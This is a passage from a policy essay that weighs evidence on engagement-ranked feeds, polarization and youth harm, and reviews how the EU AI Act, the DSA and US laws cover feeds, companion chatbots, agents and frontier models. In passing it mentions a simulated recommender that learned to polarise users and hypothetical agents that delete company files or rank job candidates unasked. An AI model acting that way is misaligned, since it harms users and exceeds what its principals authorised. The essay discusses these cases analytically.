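*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension altered the feeds of randomly chosen desktop users in one of five ways, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The first version promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and the second also demoted insults and outrage. The third added reliable news, the fourth showed political posts likely to appeal to both parties, and the fifth showed posts that contradicted stereotypes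 about Democrats and Republicans.

In a sample of 9,386 people, the five versions reduced an index of affective polarization by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties fell by 1.5 degrees. Polarization in the US has been rising by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this is equivalent to undoing two and a half years of the increase. That figure is large partly because the yearly rise is slow. A gap of 50 degrees would shrink to 48.5.

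The result is also statistically fragile. Stray and colleagues planned to test ten main outcomes. If none of the feeds had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test. All five versions moved polarization in the same direction, which supports the result, although only two were significant on their own. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, fewer than planned, but dropout was similar in every group.

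The altered feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly those whose feeds had extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes, so a feed that makes people a little less hostile can also be a little less pleasant.

The time people spent on the platforms fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. At least on X, then, the existing ranking was not maximizing the time these users spent, and a company might be able to reduce polarization without reducing engagement.

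The experiment shows that a different ranking can reduce polarization, but it doesn't show that the existing ranking caused it. Adding good news articles might reduce polarization even if the original feed hadn't contributed to it.

### YouTube and radicalisation

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues tracked what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in 2020 (*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, 2023). YouTube rarely recommended extremist channels to people who were not already following them. Most views of these channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial or gender resentment, and who often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. These findings count against the popular theory that YouTube leads ordinary viewers into a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos.

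This evidence is observational and dates from after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce the spread of borderline content. It can't show how the older system affected people or how the resentful viewers had become resentful.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site built to look like YouTube. Some participants saw politically balanced recommendations and others saw slanted ones. Even strongly slanted recommendations had little effect on opinions about policy. The rabbit-hole theory has less support than its popularity suggests, although Stray and colleagues warn that experiments on simulated platforms may not generalise to ordinary use. A short visit to an unfamiliar site differs from years of watching at home.

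The table gives the main studies of feeds and political attitudes.

| Study | What changed | People | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Audit of Twitter's ranking against chronological order | 806 | February 2023 | Angrier, more hostile political posts, which users did not prefer |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram algorithms switched off | 23,391 and 21,373 | 3 months | No detectable change in attitudes |
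| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved up or down on X | 1,256 | 10 days | Feelings towards the other party changed by about 2 degrees |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no effect on polarization or well-being |
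| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No detectable change in attitudes, polarization or well-being |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X | 9,386 | 6 months | Polarization down 0.03 standard deviations (1.5 degrees); no effect on well-being |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted recommendations on a YouTube-like site | Nearly 9,000 | Short-term | Little effect on policy opinions |

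### A small shift across a large platform

A change of 0.03 standard deviations moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, which nobody would notice in a friend. But a large platform can cause that change in a great many people at once.

Suppose that a feed makes each of its 100 million users 0.03 standard deviations more polarised than a better feed would. Suppose also that polarization follows a normal distribution, and count as "very polarised" anyone more than two standard deviations above the original average. Then

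- with the better feed, 2.28% of users are very polarised;
- with the worse feed, the threshold is only 1.97 standard deviations above the new average, and 2.44% are past it.

The difference is about 0.17 percentage points, or about 170,000 people. With 1,000 users, the same feed would push about two people over the threshold.

The figure of 170,000 depends heavily on the assumptions. The estimate of 0.03 comes from volunteers using desktop computers in one country during an election, and the true effect could plausibly be close to zero or almost twice as large. Using the unrounded 0.027 gives about 150,000 people.

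The calculation also assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. The feed may push nobody over the threshold if it affects only moderates, but the number could be much higher if it mostly affects people already close to the threshold. Even if the average stayed the same, a 1% increase in the standard deviation would put roughly 110,000 more people past the threshold.

Finally, the threshold of two standard deviations is arbitrary. No experiment has shown that people become dangerous at that point, and Stray and colleagues found no change in support for political violence. The 170,000 people have somewhat stronger feelings than before, and most were already near the threshold, so it would be wrong to say that a feed radicalised them.

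### What trials on individuals cannot measure

In all of these experiments, the researchers changed the feeds of only a small share of a platform's users, so the people who write the posts had no reason to notice. If Facebook changed its ranking for everyone, politicians and publishers would adapt, as the Polish party did when it made its posts more negative after 2018. This effect could easily be larger than the effect of showing the same posts in a different order.

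Experiments on individual users also miss most of the effect that users have on each other. A user who becomes less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, which would make her friends' feeds calmer too, but when researchers change only her feed, her friends go on sending her the same things. Stray and colleagues expect a new ranking to reduce polarization more if a platform adopts it for everyone, partly for these reasons and partly because their extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media.

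They may be right, but the effect of a full launch could also be smaller. The measure of constructive posts is only a proxy, and creators who learned what the new ranking rewarded would have a reason to imitate it, for instance by phrasing an attack on the other party in compassionate language. Creators have little reason to do this during a six-month test on a few thousand people.

The experiments may also have been too short to capture some effects. Stray and colleagues think they measured lasting effects because users generally adapt to a change in a feed within about three months. This is reasonable for habits such as how long people scroll, but less so for beliefs formed over ten years or for children who grow up with the feed. No trial has kept a control group off these systems for that long.

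A company could learn more by changing its ranking in some regions before others, since creators and friends in each region would then adapt together. Outside researchers using a browser extension can run experiments without the company's permission, but they lack its data and can't change the feed for everybody.

### Young people, compulsive use and mental health

The experiments on feeds recruited adults, so most of the evidence on teenagers is correlational. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. This link could run in either direction, because unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones for comfort. Digital technology is also a broad category that includes harmless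 activities such as messaging a cousin.

The US National Academies concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that the research they reviewed did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. They also found that social media could harm some young people and benefit others.

Better causal evidence comes from slightly older people. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses this to compare students who already had it with students who did not. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook had no News Feed until September 2006. Much of this harm therefore probably came from the service itself, and a better ranking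 algorithm would not have prevented it.

Experiments that pay adults to leave a platform also find small effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports on people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. An index of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users, compared with people who left for only one week. Deactivation removes friends, notifications and news along with the ranking, so these experiments can't show which of them caused the harm.

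The evidence that people use these apps more than they want to is stronger. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered American adults payments to use their phones less and tools to limit their screen time. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. Many people also chose to set limits, which suggests a problem with self-control. Using a model based on these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about half an hour of unwanted use a day for someone who spends 100 minutes on these apps. The sleep campaign on the Chinese video platform adds direct evidence that a recommender can increase late-night use.

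A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose a feed makes 1% of teenagers worse off by half a standard deviation, a substantial decline, and leaves the rest unaffected. The average effect is only 0.005 standard deviations. An ordinary two-group experiment would need about 1.25 million people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. None of the experiments above is nearly that large, so they can't rule out harm of this kind. Researchers would have to identify the vulnerable group in advance and study it separately.

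### Verdicts and settlements

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to Kaley, a 20-year-old who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, in the first major verdict on addictive design. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the jury found that Meta and Google had designed their apps to be addictive and had failed to protect young users.

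The jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems and whether defective design had directly caused her distress, not whether the apps had created her depression and anxiety. The companies pointed to medical records of abuse at home and said her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause. A jury can reasonably conclude that a feed harmed one person who had other troubles, but its verdict is not an estimate of how many other people the feed harms.

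The case also went well beyond ranking, as Kaley's lawyers attacked infinite scroll, notifications, autoplay and beauty filters. She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check her likes. If beauty filters caused most of the harm, giving the recommender a better objective would have helped her very little.

In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The appeals may be decided on whether federal law protects the way platforms arrange users' posts, which is a separate question from whether the posts made anyone ill.

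The second plaintiff in the Los Angeles cases settled with the other companies, then dropped his claim against Meta in July without receiving any money from it. Meta had argued that he spent an average of only 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram. Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026) quotes a law professor, Eric Goldman, who thinks neither outcome helps much in predicting the thousands of other cases, because both sides try to choose which ones reach a jury. That selection is also a reason not to treat the outcomes as a sample of what social media does to teenagers. The court scheduled three more trials, beginning on 28 October.

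In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case over whether it had misled the public about safety and failed to protect children from predators. Lee (2026), in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, reports that the jury also found Meta harmful to children's mental health. The case combined several kinds of harm, so we can infer little from the size of the award about how much harm the feed caused.

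In the biggest case, Meta settled before a verdict. In August, eight days into a federal trial in Oakland, it agreed to pay about $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The judge approved the deal the same day (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). A separate jury trial in Tennessee also ended in a settlement (CVN, *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al*, 2026). The $17 billion payment is poor evidence of how much harm Meta's apps did, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of losing, and Meta had told the court that penalties in the Oakland case could reach $1.4 trillion.

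The evidence from these cases may be more useful than their outcomes. According to an internal memo shown to the Los Angeles jury, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. In Oakland, former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their well-being. Such documents and testimony are good evidence of what a company wanted and knew, but weaker evidence about causes, since the company's researchers could also mistake a correlation for an effect.

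The Oakland settlement could produce better evidence. According to the California Attorney General, its terms include default daily time limits for minors and an overnight block that only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor will assess how well Meta's new safety features work. If the auditor compares teenagers' sleep and mood before and after the changes and publishes the results, researchers will have evidence about the age group that the feed experiments left out. That evidence would still be about limiting use, and the ranking objective might not change.

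### Which claims of harm hold up

The best-supported claim, with the strongest evidence from Twitter and X, is that engagement ranking can fill a feed with angrier and more hostile political posts than people say they want. Experiments also provide good evidence that a feed can change political opinions and that hostile posts make people dislike the other party more, though the measured effects are small and come from one country. There is fairly good evidence that people use social media more than they would like, but notifications and habit may contribute as much as ranking.

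There is only weak evidence that YouTube's recommendations radicalise ordinary viewers or that ranking algorithms are the main cause of political polarization. The experiments barely test how ranking affects creators or what years of exposure do. Either could still contribute to polarization, but showing that these effects are large would require new evidence.

It is still unclear whether engagement ranking damages young people's mental health. The Los Angeles verdict, the internal documents and the studies of college students all give reasons for concern, and a small average effect is compatible with severe harm to a few people. But none of this evidence separates the effect of the ranking objective from the effects of everything else on the phone.

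A regulator who required proof of a large effect on the typical user would therefore have little reason to classify feeds as high-risk. A regulator who counted total harm across hundreds of millions of people would have a better case for doing so, but would be relying on small effects that researchers have measured only a few times.

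## Where recommenders, chatbots and agents fall under use-based law

An engagement-ranked feed is an AI system under the EU AI Act because it infers from people's behaviour what to show them next, but it is not classed as high-risk. Chatbots and agents are harder to classify because their risk tier can depend on what the provider writes in its manual. Other laws cover part of what the Act leaves out, mostly using criteria other than purpose.

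### The amendment that would have covered large feeds

In 2023, members of the European Parliament tried to put the feeds of the largest social networks on the AI Act's high-risk list. The idea came from Green lawmakers, according to *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* (Bertuzzi, 2024). On 11 May that year, Parliament's committees approved a text that included it. The reason given in the text, as Deloitte summarises it, was that so many people use social media that it can strongly influence online safety, elections and "the shaping of public opinion and discourse". Platforms would have had to meet the Act's requirements on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight and accuracy.

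The proposed entry depended on reach as well as use, since it covered systems that recommend content on social media, but only on platforms that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already classed as very large. A small forum could have run the same software without any new duties. Parliament's text also required a listed system to pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a platform could have argued that its feed posed no such risk and was not covered. The experiments that changed adults' feeds and measured their well-being would have supported this argument, since they found no detectable effect.

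Parliament, the Council and the Commission left the entry out of the final law, which does not explain why. The closest it comes to a reason is Recital 118, under which AI inside a very large platform is already subject to the DSA's rules on managing risk, and the platform is presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the AI Act unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The overlap was already obvious in 2023. Deloitte notes that Parliament's text suggested that complying with the AI Act should help platforms comply with the DSA, and that the same authorities could enforce both. A negotiator could reasonably have doubted that a second set of paperwork would add much.

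This gap comes from what the list includes, not from classifying systems by use. Legislators could have named large feeds without measuring how strongly they optimise. But the omission is hard to repair because the Commission can only add uses within the eight existing areas. A feed's effect on elections might fit under "democratic processes", but a teenager's compulsive scrolling fits none of the areas.

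### Influence without intent

The high-risk list includes AI intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote, as long as voters see the output directly. The European Commission reads this narrowly in paragraph 437 of its May 2026 draft guidelines. A system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". General content recommenders that also show political posts are therefore not high-risk, even though the Commission concedes that they can influence political opinions.

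A system's risk classification does not depend on whether it actually influences anyone. A party's chatbot is high-risk even if it persuades nobody, while X's algorithm is not high-risk even though it changed people's political opinions in the 2023 experiment.

| System | Class in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General feed that includes political posts | Not high-risk | Influence is not its purpose |
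| Software that targets political advertisements | High-risk | Its purpose is to influence voters |
| Quiz that matches voters with parties | High-risk | Steers people towards a party |
| Party's chatbot that argues for a candidate | High-risk | Its purpose is to persuade |
| General chatbot that declines to give voting advice | Not high-risk | Has sufficient safeguards |
| Software that targets job advertisements on social media | High-risk | Affects who hears about a vacancy |

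A social network could run several of these systems at once. Use-based law would put the software that picks a political advertisement in the strictest class, but not the software that picks the angry political post just below it.

The narrow reading has some merit. Almost anything that shows people news can influence how they vote, so an entry without a test of intention might cover a newspaper's list of its most-read articles. The Commission also points out that political persuasion is legitimate. But an engagement objective contains no political aim, so a feed that maximises engagement falls outside an entry that requires intention, however much it changes people's politics. Any law that classifies systems by intended purpose has this problem, because side effects of optimisation are by definition unintended. Parliament's 2023 entry avoided it by specifying what the software does and where.

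The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of organisations that support democracy, had warned earlier that the requirement of intention would keep nearly every AI application out of the election entry. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), EPD's response to the draft, is more positive and describes the scope as much broader than EPD expected. EPD wants a separate category for recommenders and moderation systems specifically tuned to promote or suppress electoral content, but does not ask the Commission to include general feeds.

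That would cover a platform that secretly boosted one party before a vote. It would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can see that a feed favours one side but not whether an engineer chose this or the software learned it from clicks. The experiment on X, for instance, could not show which of these led the feed to favour conservative posts.

### A back door through creators' incomes

Bertuzzi raised the possibility that recommender feeds could also be high-risk under the employment entry, which covers "access to self-employment". Someone who makes a living from cookery videos, for example, depends on a feed for income. The Commission's draft partly supports this reading. It treats a platform that ranks plumbers for householders as high-risk because the ranking affects who gets work, and a feed does much the same for video creators.

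The comparison is imperfect because the householder is choosing a person to hire, while the viewer is choosing a video. Under a footnote in the draft, software for assessing tender offers is high-risk only if it in effect selects or excludes the self-employed person behind the offer. Ranking a video looks more like ranking an offer, though a feed that scores whole accounts comes closer to ranking people.

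Software that suspends accounts might be easier to bring under use-based law. The draft says that permanently suspending someone's account on a platform they work through deprives them of their professional activity, and that long or frequent suspensions can have similar effects.

Even if a court accepted the argument for feeds, it would be a strange way to regulate them. The feed would be high-risk because of its effect on the cook's earnings, regardless of its effect on a 14-year-old who stays up until 3 a.m. watching her. Viewers might still benefit, since the provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks to health as well as to work.

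### The limits of the ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation whatever tier a system is in. A regulator using the main ban has to show that:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people consequently make decisions they would not otherwise have made;
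- those decisions cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies even if a system uses no manipulative technique, but only if it distorts behaviour and causes significant harm.

The words "or effect" make these bans broader than the high-risk tier in one respect, because a provider need not have intended the harm. They could apply to a system like Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender, which learned to polarise its users. But its developers never asked for that strategy, so lawyers would argue about whether the technique was "purposefully" manipulative. No researcher has found a real feed using such a strategy.

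An ordinary feed is a poor fit. It mostly shows people things they respond to, and a regulator would have to connect a particular technique to an impaired decision and then to serious harm. A shift of 1.5 degrees on a feeling thermometer would not be enough. Recital 29 also protects common and legitimate commercial practices such as lawful advertising.

The ban could still matter in extreme cases. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of a children's game that uses AI to personalise unpredictable rewards and encourage compulsive play. But a ban is all or nothing, and officials will understandably hesitate to impose one on a service that much of Europe uses every day.

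### Sorting platforms by reach

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that feeds should be regulated under a different law, the DSA. It puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The service's purpose makes little difference, so the class includes shops and an encyclopaedia as well as video apps.

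Under Article 34, a very large platform must assess its systemic risks every year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These society-wide risks include harm to elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. The platform must consider how its recommender contributes to them. Article 35 then requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, which can include changing the algorithm. It must also pay for independent audits and offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

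These duties suit feeds better than rules written for hiring software do, because they concern effects rather than purposes and continue after launch, when most of the evidence appears. A platform with 44 million users is exempt from them but still has other duties under the DSA. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, explains that Article 28 requires all platforms open to minors, except micro and small firms, to protect children's privacy, safety and security. The Commission's guidelines on that duty recommend making accounts private by default and changing recommenders to reduce exposure to harmful content.

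The main drawback is that each platform assesses itself first. The law doesn't specify how much harm is too much, so the company and the regulator can disagree in good faith about whether the same small average effect needs fixing.

### Enforcement against addictive design

The Commission began using these duties against engagement-based design in earnest in 2026. The dates below are for preliminary findings, which a company can contest before the Commission makes a final decision.

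| Date | Service | Preliminary finding |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Inadequate protection of minors |
| 10 July 2026 | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed |

In February, the Commission argued that TikTok's stream of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". A fine can reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance achieved the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

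Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) covers the July case against Meta. According to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Kommission verlangt grundlegende Änderungen von Instagram und Facebook* (2026), the Commission wants less personalised recommendations, effective limits on screen time and better parental controls. Less personalisation would require changing the ranking itself, which the $17 billion American settlement may leave unchanged.

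The November case is the most relevant to the argument about optimisation. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the legal basis is the Commission's view that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor took effective measures against it.

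The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that the feed made the average teenager depressed, which nobody has proved. It can act when a company has not carefully examined a plausible, serious risk. The weakness of this approach is that a company may be able to satisfy part of the complaint by writing a better assessment.

It is also slow. The Commission opened its main case against TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to reach the first of these findings on its design. The case against TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos, moved much faster. It opened in April 2024 and ended in August, when TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. A new rewards programme is much easier to remove than the feed on which the whole business depends.

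The AI Act's high-risk tier does not cover large feeds, but another EU law, the DSA, does. How effective the DSA is here depends on whether these cases lead to changes in how the feeds rank content.

### American laws that define a feed by how it ranks

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors. Both define such a feed roughly as one that selects or orders users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. The laws make exceptions for content such as search results and posts from accounts the viewer follows. A platform needs a parent's consent to show a child an addictive feed, but not to show a chronological one.

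This definition concerns what Schuett calls the technical approach. It is easier to apply than a test of intention, because an inspector can check which data the ranking uses without guessing at anyone's motives or waiting for evidence of harm.

But personalisation is only loosely connected to addiction. Facebook's feed would have counted as addictive whether its ranking treated a long comment as worth 30 likes or one. A personalised feed that optimised for what teenagers say they are glad to have seen would also count, yet a platform could show every child the same list of the most provocative videos in the country without meeting the definition. The laws also assume that a chronological feed is safer. Nobody has tested this on children, and the evidence from adults is mixed.

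The American laws face a constitutional problem that the DSA does not. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argued that California's law violates free speech because choosing posts is a form of expression. In September 2025, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit declined to block the feed restrictions. It reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, so NetChoice could not defeat the rule for every platform at once. Individual companies could still argue that their own feeds deserve protection. The court did block a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default.

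New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules, which were still in draft in September 2025.

### When a chatbot has too many purposes

A general-purpose chatbot can help with hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan, all of which are on the AI Act's high-risk list. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission would count feasible and foreseeable uses like these as intended unless the provider consistently excluded them.

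A slogan such as "one assistant for everything your business does" covers recruitment without mentioning it. The whole product could then be high-risk, and the provider would have to show that its data, accuracy and oversight are suitable for uses it may never have studied. Few providers could do this for hiring, credit and education at the same time.

To qualify for the lower tier, a provider has to exclude those uses clearly and concretely in all its materials, including instructions, contracts and advertising. This means giving up some sales, or at least not marketing the system for those uses.

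That is a real drawback, and it makes the rule harder to evade than if a simple declaration were enough. But the exclusion changes only the provider's description of the model, which can still rank CVs as easily as before. If a customer uses it for hiring anyway, the provider's duties may pass to the customer.

The draft sets a better test for elections, under which a general chatbot stays out of the high-risk tier if it has sufficient safeguards, such as declining to advise people how to vote or giving only neutral information about the process. Officials can check this by asking the chatbot whom to vote for. EPD welcomes the idea but complains that the Commission has buried it in the text, leaving its scope unclear, along with which safeguards are sufficient. If the Commission applied the same test to hiring and credit, a chatbot's class would depend more on its behaviour and less on its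 paperwork.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, pose a hazard similar to that of a recommendation feed, because a company that earns money from long conversations has a reason to make people reluctant to leave. Companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses, so a text-based companion normally falls outside that tier. It must still make clear that it is a machine, and the bans on manipulation apply to it.

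The Act's high-risk list includes emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A companion chatbot that its provider advertises as detecting sadness in a user's voice could therefore be high-risk, while one that infers the same sadness from typed messages is not. The distinction makes sense as a rule about biometric data but has little to do with whether users become dependent on the chatbot.

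The DSA covers chatbots less fully than feeds. It defines an online platform as a service that stores what users provide and distributes it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot does not fit that definition, although a chatbot's search function might count as a search engine.

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would regulate AI companions directly. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* aims to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. Providers of companions that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to Roeingh (2026) in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*. The same duty would apply to general conversational chatbots as the proposal defines them, so a provider could not avoid the duty by calling its companion an assistant.

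Roeingh asks how to tell engagement from dependency, and how a provider can test for a harm that may take months to develop. Researchers had the same difficulties with feeds. A developer can count how often a lonely teenager comes back, but one who returns every day may be getting worse or may have found something that helps.

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that are "capable of" meeting a person's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. Because this definition depends on what the software can do rather than what it is for, the law could cover a general chatbot that people confide in, even if its developer never meant it to be a companion.

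Companions are another gap in the AI Act's list, since keeping someone company is a use. European officials seem aware of this gap. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, discussed companions and agents as possible subjects for its advice on 16 November.

### Agents that choose their own tasks

A vendor might split a hiring product into five agents that separately find candidates, read their CVs, check their qualifications, compare them and write to the best ones, then claim that each does only a minor task. Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft has a sensible answer to this. The Commission would assess the agents as a single system if their linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. An exemption for one agent would not help the vendor if the agents together influenced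 who got the job. A genuinely separate part, such as a scheduler, could still be left out of that system.

That answer depends on someone having intended the high-risk purpose. A restaurant owner might tell a general-purpose agent to find someone to cover the kitchen next month. The agent searches professional sites, ranks 30 cooks and messages the top three. A specialised product that did this would be high-risk, because the draft's examples include software that searches online profiles and draws up shortlists. But this agent's vendor has consistently excluded recruitment from its permitted uses, and the owner never asked for a ranking.

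The owner takes on the provider's duties if she has changed the system's purpose, but it is not clear that she has, because she described a result and the agent chose the method. If she has, a one-sentence instruction has given her the duties of a software company. If she hasn't, nobody has to test whether the agent ignores older cooks or those with foreign names.

The vendor could prevent this by building the agent to refuse to rank job candidates. The agent would need similar refusals for credit, education and every other listed use, and it would have to recognise each use when it came up partway through a harmless task. This is harder than blocking questions about how to vote.

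This gap is inherent in classifying systems by use. The provider must classify a system before selling it, but an agent's uses emerge afterwards, with each instruction it receives. A longer list of high-risk uses would not help, because a general agent could then be put to a high-risk use in more ways, and its provider would have to write more exclusions.

Some of an agent's hazards also have little to do with the field it is used in. An agent with access to a company's files could delete them while booking a train ticket. The accident would result from the agent's permission to delete files, so it would be a poor reason to classify ticket booking as high-risk.

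### Before release and inside the company

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin when a provider puts a system on the market or into service. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point, apart from tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research. The draft guidelines mention this second exemption for academics who model how people vote.

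The exemption is easy to defend for most software, because developers discard many versions of a program and documenting each one as if it were for sale would be wasteful. They also may not have decided what the product is for. The exemption is harder to defend when an unreleased system can affect outsiders, as an agent with internet access can. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

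The law also covers systems that a company builds for itself, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. A bank that builds a CV screener for its own staff has the duties of a provider even if it never sells the screener. An AI laboratory whose engineers rely on an internal coding agent has arguably gone beyond testing the agent and put it into service. But writing software is not on the high-risk list, so the agent triggers no high-risk duties, however much access it has to the laboratory's systems.

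The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have a similar limit. Recital 97 excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights are not affected. Whether this exclusion covers a private model that a laboratory uses to build its next public one depends on how "essential" is interpreted.

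Use-based law misses unreleased systems mainly because of when it begins to apply. Product-safety law traditionally applies from the point of sale, because an unsold product cannot harm a customer. A capability tier that applied from the same point would also miss experiments on unreleased systems. Applying the law earlier would be harder with a use-case tier, however, because a model in training often has no declared use, though it already has test results and a known amount of training compute.

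## Sorting by capability

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States use training compute to identify the models that need the most care, and they can also rely on tests of what a finished model can do. Two American critics of both methods would instead single out companies by how much they spend on AI research.

### Counting operations

Training compute is a total number of arithmetic operations and not a speed, so a developer can't reduce it by training more slowly. A common rule of thumb is

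training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the model.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

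The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model in the example took 3.6 times that many, so its provider would have to assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses, though the provider could argue that the model is an exception. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, well above what the model used. To reach that threshold without making the model bigger, the developer would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

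Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research shows that models above 10²⁶ operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The figure appeared in an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Most of that bill's supporters defended the figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

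### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the first version's main test for coverage was whether training a model took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute. The replacement drops the cost test and copies California's two levels.

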